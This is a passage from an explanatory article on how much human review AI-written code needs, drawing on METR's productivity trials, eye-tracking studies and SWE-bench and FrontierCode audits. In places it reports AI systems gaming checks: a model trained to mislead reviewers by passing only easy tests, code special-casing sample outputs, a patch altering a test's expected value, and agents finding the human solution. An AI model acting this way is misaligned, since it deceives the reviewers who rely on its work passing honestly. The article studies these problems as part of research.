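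Developers also said that the tools did worse in large, complicated projects. One described an agent making "weird changes" elsewhere in the project that took time to find and remove.

These problems combined for one participant, who maintains a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser and did 19 tasks for the trial over about a month of weekends. When asked to write many similar tests, the AI kept failing to follow the conventions in the neighbouring test files, so the developer had to keep checking its work and rewording the prompt. It would then produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again, often in strange ways. On another task, a model kept adding a constant that isn't in the relevant web standard, and produced arguments for including it. None of these faults looked like an attempt to game a test. The developer found the repetitive tasks more fun with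 AI but doubted that they went faster.

#### Too much faith in the tool

The fifth explanation is that participants didn't notice the AI was slowing them down. They were always free to work without it, so if they had noticed, they could have stopped using it and the slowdown should have disappeared. Someone who thinks a tool saves 20% of their time has little reason to stop using it, and will probably prompt it again when the first answer is bad.

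### Objections to the trial

The most obvious problem is the small sample of sixteen developers. The interval's lower end of +2% is close to no effect, and another way of estimating the uncertainty, which allows for chance in the choice of developers as well as tasks, gives a somewhat wider interval. Becker has said that a study this small should change people's beliefs only modestly.

For tasks with recordings, METR found a slowdown of 24% using the developers' self-reported times and 25% using the length of the videos, so relying on self-reports made little difference for these tasks. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the time for later revisions. When they tried deliberately extreme assumptions in both directions, they still found slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

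Hourly pay might have encouraged developers to work slowly, but that would affect both groups of tasks unless they slowed down more when they had AI. Becker saw nothing in the recordings that persuaded him they were working slowly for the money. AI may instead have led them to do more on each task. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more code relative to the task's expected length, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than the others.

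#### Did they know how to use the tools?

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before the trial. In a blog post about the trial, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that AI tools are harder to learn than most people expect and that the participants were still learning to use them.

The data offer little support for this, at least over short periods. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made no meaningful difference either. Willison pointed to one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience who worked faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer told METR that they had started with more than 100 hours of experience, and this developer had been slower. With both included, the estimated speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours of experience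 falls from about 25% to roughly zero.

Rush replied to Willison that earlier trials had found gains among people with similar or less experience, so inexperience doesn't explain why METR's result was different. But Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial couldn't test. Rush also pointed out that people who use AI for everything may get worse at working without it, so future trials could measure a larger benefit from AI even if the AI hadn't improved.

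#### Does the result apply elsewhere?

METR agrees that the setting was unusual. Familiar code, high standards and very large projects made it harder for AI to help. METR explicitly doesn't claim that AI slows down most developers, and it says the results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

This objection limits the result in a way that the others don't. Still, the setting is useful for studying review because the participants were the people best placed to judge whether a change was right. If checking AI code took them a lot of time, lack of knowledge was presumably not the only reason. Less knowledgeable people may check faster because they miss more.

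Most participants did their tasks in February and March 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, so the 19% figure is best read as a finding about that period.

### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see what had changed since the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The experiment covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The basic design was the same, but METR now paid developers $50 an hour. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had also become common among open-source developers.

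The table gives the results of both experiments. A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Effect on a task that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 23 minutes more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 22 minutes less |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 5 minutes less |

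Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither group's result is firm evidence of a speed-up. The experiment also had problems, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit of AI had grown since early 2025.

The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

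These choices remove the tasks where AI is likely to help most. Suppose AI saves a developer 80% of the time on five tasks and nothing on five others. If the developer submits only the second five, the experiment will find that AI has no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting to study. The lower pay probably made the problem worse.

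METR noticed other problems, and it isn't obvious that all of them make the measured gain from AI too small. Some developers had trouble saying how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed when they used AI. If the AI-assisted work was less careful, part of the time saved would be lost later to review or repair. Some were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Calling the result a "likely lower bound" is reasonable on balance, but the experiment can't prove that it is one.

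Even with perfect data, the follow-up would only estimate total time per task. A lower total could mean that checking had become quicker, that developers were checking less carefully, or that agents saved enough writing time for developers to check more and still finish sooner. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, which seems right given how much the tools had improved. But we can't tell from those interviews and surveys how the 9% changed.

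### Later estimates

As experiments became harder to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about how AI had changed their work. In the results, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks quick to do. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive display of their data that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project.

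METR doubts that the gains are this large. Developers it had studied earlier misjudged the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

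METR's latest experiment didn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from late November in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result suggests that better models can still make people much faster. But the pilot compared one AI model with another, so it can't replace the 2025 trial, which compared working with AI to working without it. The task may also have been easier to check than most pull requests, because anyone can time a script, although they still have to check that it does the same job as before.

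None of these later figures separates checking from other work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) comes closer, with a survey that asked developers twice about six kinds of work. In the second round, 82% said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. Reviewing was the only kind of work for which the average answer didn't show a reduction. Some participants said they had become less cautious over time, while one said AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

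These are perceptions too, and METR's trial is a good reason not to trust the exact amounts. The contrast between writing and reviewing is more believable, because the developers in the trial had a fairly good sense of where AI helped more and where it helped less, even though they were wrong about whether it saved them time overall.

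## Laboratory experiments on people reviewing AI-labelled code

METR's trial timed developers checking code they had just asked an AI to write, so the code differed from one review to the next. A laboratory experiment can keep the code the same and change only what reviewers believe about its author. In several such experiments, people who thought a machine had written the code looked at it longer or in different places. Only one found that they also dealt with more of its faults, and none tested whether reviewers notice a gamed test.

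### Longer looks at labelled code

For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners with an average of seven years' experience from 20 European software organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers asked them to imagine a company that allowed code from an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as developers labelled it. The chatbot was fictional, and people had written all the code. It came from two open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, and the researchers had planted some faults in it.

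The labels covered seven segments of code, including one with two lines and one with 25. Some participants saw each segment with the label and others saw it without, so the comparison is between identical lines of code.

Khojah and colleagues used two measures of eye movement, total fixation time and saccade length. A fixation is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and the total fixation time on a segment shows how long someone spent taking it in. A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. The researchers took short saccades as a sign of close reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

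They modelled the fixation time on a segment as a random quantity with average *α*/*β*, where

log *α* = *c* + (*γ* + *τ*)·*L*

*L* is 1 if the segment carried the label and 0 if it didn't. *c* covers the reviewer, the segment and the order of the files, *γ* is the general effect of the label, and *τ* adjusts that effect for each segment. The label therefore multiplies the average time by *e*^(*γ*+*τ*). The estimate for *γ* was 0.33, which without the *τ* adjustment means about 39% more time, with a 95% credible interval of roughly 9% to 75%.

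The increase was largest for code that took longer to read. Reviewers spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on the 25-line segment with the label than without it. They spent about 5 seconds (33%) longer on six lines with nested conditions, and the label made little difference on very short segments. Reading speeds varied so much that the estimates for single segments are imprecise. The 60% increase is some evidence that complexity matters, but it is not a reliable estimate for a pull request of a thousand lines.

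Saccades averaged 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label, and for most segments the difference was only two or three pixels. Khojah and colleagues concluded that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

That conclusion relies heavily on saccade length. A reviewer can make saccades of the usual length and still pause longer between them to think. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which longer fixations on buggy code were associated with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful.

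#### What reviewers said they did

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said the label hadn't changed their approach or their criteria. One engineer soon decided that "it's all code" and needed the same care. The other 12 said they looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on readability and the project's conventions, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. The eye movements of these 12 did not differ consistently from those of the other 20.

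Participants also explained why complicated code slowed them down. A game developer said that when a person writes something strangely complex, there is probably a reason for it, but the same code from an AI immediately looks odd. Reviewers who can't assume there is a reason for the complexity have to work out whether there is one.

#### What the label included

The code was identical with and without the label, so the extra time came from the label. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the segment on the screen and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with a description of its purpose, which is worth doing whoever wrote the code.

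Khojah and colleagues also didn't score how many planted faults people found, and they told participants that they wouldn't. They measured time within the segments rather than the effect on the whole review, so participants may have offset part of the extra time they spent on labelled code by spending less on everything else. Participants had no tests to run or read, because the researchers wanted to see how they understood the code itself.

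### Looking at the tests instead of the code

An experiment from before coding agents did include tests. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to accept or reject six fixes to jFreeChart, a Java charting library. They randomly labelled each fix as the work of a person or an automated repair program, regardless of which had written it. Students spent more time on the code around the bug when the label named a person, and more time on the tests when it named the program.

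With only ten students, this result is tentative. The students also rated the supposedly machine-made fixes as less readable, which may be why they turned to the tests. In 2020 those tests were at least the project's own, because that kind of repair program used existing tests.

A coding agent can edit the tests as well as the code. Patch (a) to `parse_duration` changed a test's expected value, and the new test agrees with the code, so studying the test alone won't reveal a problem. In patches (b) and (c), the fault is in the function, so studying the tests leaves the reviewer less time to find it there.

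Some reviewers still rely mainly on tests to catch errors in AI code. In a study by Khojah and colleagues, one engineer said they would glance at AI code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depend on the test cases. A less experienced developer was more wary and thought AI code might pass the tests and still be logically wrong.

### When the label makes no difference

A label may matter less to people who use AI every day. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code in late 2025. One sentence in each description told them whether the author had used AI. This disclosure had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. However, they rated identical code as worse when the author had a junior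 title.

Earlier experiments had found a penalty for AI. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), software engineers rejected patches more often when the label named a machine as the author. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, reported that engineers rated an author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI. Butler and colleagues point out that the competence penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of their own participants used AI to write code.

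The difference may also come from the label. A plain sentence is easier to miss than a highlighted block, and Butler and colleagues didn't check that everyone had noticed the sentence. Some participants clearly had, because 28 of the 238 comments they wrote after reviewing code with the AI sentence mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published results cover opinions and comment counts, not how long people took or how many bugs they found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began to require at least one.

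Outside a review experiment, people may look at AI code less closely than at a colleague's. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) compared programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with programmers working in pairs, where one person types and the other watches and advises. Those using Copilot made fewer and shorter fixations on the code. Working with a partner differs from working with a tool, so the gap may not be due to trust. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that the longer looks in Khojah and colleagues' laboratory carry over to normal work, especially if people grow less cautious with experience, as some developers say they have.

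### Does the extra time find more faults?

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured both attention and results. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code from Copilot, with 20 minutes to check and repair each one. Half the participants were told that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who weren't, 11 didn't realise it.

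Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, provide a useful comparison that has nothing to do with AI. They repeated much of the jFreeChart experiment with 37 students, but their labels gave the priority of the fix and the seniority of its author. (A stray caption in the paper describes students working with Copilot or a human peer. That comparison is the subject of Salib and Sharafi (2026), in *AI or Ally?*, and not of this experiment.)

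| Experiment | Comparison | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues, 10 students | Repair program or person named as author | 348 or 350 seconds per review | 65% or 60% of verdicts correct |
| Yabesi and colleagues, 37 students | High or low priority | 449 or 406 seconds per review | 70% or 63% of verdicts correct |
| Tang and colleagues, 28 participants | Told or not told that Copilot wrote the code | 254 or 207 seconds of fixations per program | 58% or 45% of bugs fixed |

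Only Tang and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in results (*p* = 0.04). In the experiment by Bertram and colleagues, each label appeared on about 30 reviews, so the gap in accuracy is one or two verdicts. Yabesi and colleagues showed that a high-priority label alone could add 43 seconds to a review and draw attention to the tests, but the seven-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The author's seniority made no clear difference to time or accuracy.

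The extra review time in Tang and colleagues' experiment seems worthwhile. Participants who knew about Copilot fixed about 1.6 more of the 12 bugs, and their total fixation time across the three programs was less than two and a half minutes longer. They also reported more effort.

This result is a poor measure of the effort needed to catch a bug in review. Fixing a bug takes more work than finding it, and the participants who knew about Copilot also seem to have used it more for their repairs, which may have helped them. Everyone had also been asked to look for faults, and every piece of code they checked had at least one. In real reviews, if one change in ten has a fault, the effort of catching it includes the extra scrutiny of the other nine.

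The participants also encountered special-casing. In one program, Copilot had written conditions that returned the sample outputs from the task description rather than computing them. Four participants said this confused them. One had assumed that the hard-coded numbers had a special meaning, and only later realised that the AI had copied the example. So a special case can take extra time to review even when it is in plain view, because a reasonable reader first looks for a legitimate explanation. Tang and colleagues didn't report separately how long this took. They had also chosen prompts that made Copilot produce errors, so the example doesn't show how common such code is.

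### Wrong programs that pass simple tests

The experiment that comes closest to testing gamed code used small models that are now well out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) began by observing how people check a program, and found that they wrote two or three simple tests on average. The researchers then trained a model on programming problems with about 34 tests each, but rewarded it only for passing the two easiest.

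Ten students with Python experience judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

Training barely improved the programs, but the students approved 14 percentage points more of them. To compare results on the same problems, Wen and colleagues looked at those the model got wrong both before and after training. The students accepted 30% of the wrong programs from before training and 48% of those from after it. Review time rose by only 3%, from 540 to 558 seconds, so a manager who tracked only time would not have noticed that the students were accepting more wrong programs.

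The students' tests were part of the problem. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student tried. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on testing. Trying a fresh input on `parse_duration` is still good advice, but one as simple as the old input may not reveal a bug. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

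It is debatable whether this counts as test gaming. The model never saw the students' tests, and a program that works on easy inputs and fails on hard ones may just be an incomplete solution. Wen and colleagues describe it as hacking the tests, but they didn't sort the wrong programs into shortcuts and genuine mistakes. The students also had only the tests they wrote themselves. A passing CI result might have made them more trusting or saved them some work.

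None of these experiments measured whether reviewers notice that a pull request passed CI because of an altered test or a special case, or how long they take to notice. Researchers could measure this by enlarging the `parse_duration` patches and giving each reviewer one without revealing which. Comparing (b) with (c) would show whether a special case takes longer to catch than an honest mistake.

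Even that would miss the time reviewers spend checking honest changes for gaming. To measure this time, the researchers could give all the reviewers the same honest changes and truthfully tell half of them that the author could not see or edit the tests. If those reviewers finished sooner and caught just as many ordinary errors, the difference would be the time the others spent checking for gaming.

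## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass the tests

The people in those experiments judged code from projects they didn't run, whereas a maintainer knows what the code is for and what the project will accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for real issues in their own projects and would have merged only about two in five of those that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which their projects had merged, so strict reviewing explains some of the rejections of AI-written patches.

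### How METR ran the study

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 SWE-bench issues that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. After a model submits its patch, the benchmark runs two sets of tests: those that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and still should. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that experienced engineers could complete about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Editing the tests doesn't help a model, because the benchmark runs the project's own copies. The prompt described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also tells models not to edit them.

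METR used patches that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had already collected from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches covered 95 issues in scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Two maintainers reviewed the patches for scikit-learn, and one reviewed those for each of the other projects.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the old code, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They reviewed 296 AI patches, apparently 265 that had passed the tests and, for a side check, 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same issues. METR didn't tell them where each patch came from, although some may have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style. Maintainers saw several attempts at the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher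 or more lenient.

### How many passing patches they would merge

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as the highest rate a model could realistically reach with these reviewers, and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patch on 34% of issues, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

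On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their merge rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points above them after it. These two gaps are enough to work out the average rates. If *m* is the average merge rate, the adjustment raises it from *m* to *m*/0.68, so

*m*/0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7

and *m* is about 23%. Adding 34.9 gives an average test score of about 58%. So out of 100 issues, a typical model in the study passed the tests on 58, and the maintainers would have merged its patch on 23.

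Maintainers would have merged about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after adjusting for noise in their decisions. METR says that, even with this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejected share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

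The adjusted figure is fairer for judging the models, but the unadjusted one better reflects a reviewer's workload, because a maintainer has to read a patch before rejecting it, even for a fussy reason. At these rates, a maintainer reads about two and a half passing AI patches for every one worth merging, compared with one and a half human patches. The comparison favors the human patches, which had already satisfied a reviewer once. Human developers also usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had only one attempt and received none.

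METR's error estimates also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 such patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its gap may reflect that person's judgment more than the project.

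#### Are merge rates catching up?

METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a much larger standard error, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026) goes further, arguing that merge rates showed no trend in 2025, though its author admits to counting any slight upward trend as no trend. Five models are too few to establish whether there was one.

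METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
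| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact minutes are uncertain, because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts the large difference between the last two columns, but not the trend within either column.

### Why they turned patches down

Maintainers who requested changes chose one of three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR charts the share for each reason without printing the numbers, but describes how the shares changed from model to model.

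Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do their main task. With Claude Opus 4, the share of patches maintainers would merge barely rose. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4, but its patches fared worse with maintainers because its code quality was much lower than that of the Anthropic models.

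Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and that good style is largely a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The results for human-written patches give this some support, since maintainers accepted only 68% of them but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections were therefore over details.

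But taste doesn't explain most of the gap for AI patches. When METR counted every passing patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores still trailed their test results by 23.8 points, before any adjustment for the human patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* also cites METR's finding that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. These take longer to find than a broken naming rule, which a maintainer can see in seconds, because a patch that leaves the bug in place may look fine until someone works out the cause.

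METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, but it published neither figure. Together, these figures would have given a direct estimate of how much effort people who know the code well spend on verification, and shown whether bad patches take longer to review than good ones.

### What the setting left out

The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration (CI) results because METR couldn't run the projects' checks on such old code. METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests and asked them to review without CI, which may have made some of them more cautious. Two other choices helped the AI. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches by hand.

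METR doesn't regard the results as a limit on what the models could do. Better prompts might fix many of the quality problems, and a model that received the maintainer's comments could often have repaired its patch. Such feedback would raise the merge rate, but the maintainer would have to spend time reviewing the patch again.

The models are also old, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 several generations behind the current best. According to The Decoder, Becker, who also worked on this study, said that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every few months.

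### Larger changes

The human fixes in the March study changed only about 17 lines on average. The previous August, METR had looked at larger changes, averaging more than 500 lines. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from METR's randomized trial. These tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

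Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function wrong. The sample is tiny, and these reviewers weren't maintainers and knew that an AI had written the code. Still, the lack of adequate tests was the only fault all four shared, and the March reviewers had been told to overlook it. Their merge rates would probably have been lower under normal rules, unless someone had told the models to write tests.

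METR also estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each pull request mergeable, or 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, with none under 15. These are rough guesses based on comparing each attempt with the human version. A developer who would need 78 minutes to write the change could save up to 52 by starting from a passing pull request. Writing the prompt, waiting, and finding out what needs fixing would reduce that saving, but METR didn't estimate how long those take.

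METR checked these patches for special-casing and found none, which is unsurprising because the agent never saw the tests. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

### Stronger tests find some of the wrong patches

A maintainer's verdict combines several judgments, including whether the code works. Researchers can check that judgment separately by running more tests on patches that have already passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this for three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified.

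SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original fix, so a patch can break something that other tests cover and still pass. Wang and colleagues first ran every test file the projects already had, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed. A project with ordinary CI would have caught these failures before anyone reviewed the patches.

Next, they used a language model to write new tests on which the AI patch and the developer's fix gave different results. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From both checks, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these errors had inflated the tools' scores by about six points.

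One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When users switched off its automatic simplification, creating an ordinary point with coordinates (1, 2) crashed with an error about imaginary numbers. SymPy was checking whether each coordinate had an imaginary part. With simplification off, the function that extracts this part returned an unsimplified expression, which Python counted as "true" even when its value was zero. The developer changed the check to test whether the imaginary part was different from zero, while the AI patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off.

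Both versions stop the crash and pass the benchmark's tests. But the AI patch lets users create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which SymPy is supposed to forbid. Although the patch added only one condition, Wang and colleagues couldn't see this problem from the diff alone. They had to read the definitions of two other functions to find out why the crash happened.

A later audit by Ma, Mikek and colleagues used the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches and found a difference for just under a third of them. That is close to the 29.6% for much older tools, although auditors may also have become better at finding differences. If most of the differences were again debatable, far fewer than a third of Opus 4.8's passing patches were wrong.

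An error rate of 11% is also far below the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected. The studies covered different tools, and Wang and colleagues counted only clear mistakes. Even so, the gap suggests that a better test suite would still miss much of what maintainers object to.

### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also reject working solutions, for example by requiring a particular function name or error message that the issue never mentions. Scores then understate what the models can do.

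OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and concluded that it no longer measured progress usefully, because its design was flawed and its tasks had probably appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and software engineers checked the 731 public tasks, with five engineers reviewing each suspicious one, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

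The engineers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken. They judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or instructions that left out or contradicted what the tests required. On this benchmark, tests that rejected reasonable work therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than tests that accepted bad work.

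Overly strict tests could matter for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When METR checked 31 failing patches for 27 issues, it found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. METR didn't choose those patches at random, but if about 4% of failing patches were mergeable, the average merge rate would rise by less than two percentage points, which would close very little of the gap.

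An overly strict test can also take up a reviewer's time in an ordinary project. The agent can read the tests there and adapt its code to them, so it is less likely to fail them. But it may make good code worse to pass a bad test, and the reviewer then has to notice that the test was the problem.

### FrontierCode and the current models

*FrontierCode* is a newer benchmark that tries to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

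For every task, the maintainer lists what a patch must do. Some requirements are blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge, while others concern qualities such as readability. Hidden tests check whether the code works. Other automated checks limit which files the patch may touch and run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A language model grades qualities that are hard to test. No maintainer reads each patch, so the score depends on how well the written list captures the maintainer's judgment. To find loopholes, the task writers tried to pass their own grading with deliberately bad solutions.

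One task shows what such a list can catch. The task was to send all of a C++ project's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass, but the maintainer had made this a blocker. If someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would end up there.

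Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects, and 43% more blockers than the previous version. The table shows how the top four models at launch scored on both versions.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
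| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

Newer models have come out since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two of them in November and reported improvements in coding.

A patch scores zero on FrontierCode if it fails any blocker. Otherwise it earns points for each requirement it meets, so a model's score is not its merge rate. A model that clears every blocker on 60% of its attempts, and earns an average of 76% of the points on those attempts, would score about 46%. The share of patches that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

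We also can't treat the difference between 45.5% and METR's 23% as progress, because the tasks and graders are different. FrontierCode is deliberately hard, and its standard may be stricter than that of real projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its checks often found subtle cases that the merged version missed, so some human work that passed review might also fail FrontierCode's checks.

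Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own models (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). There is little sign that it biased the new version in its own favour. Its SWE-2 model scored 50.0% on version 1.1, ahead of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, but 23.9% on version 2.0, behind both. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now includes separate runs of the benchmark, and gives an otherwise passing attempt zero if the agent looked up forbidden solution material.

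Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, an issue may report a bug in one function when a similar function has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. If the agent fixes only the first, the omission is especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because every line of the diff can be correct and every test can pass. The reviewer will find the second bug only by looking at code that the agent didn't change.

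## Which AI pull requests are merged and why others are rejected

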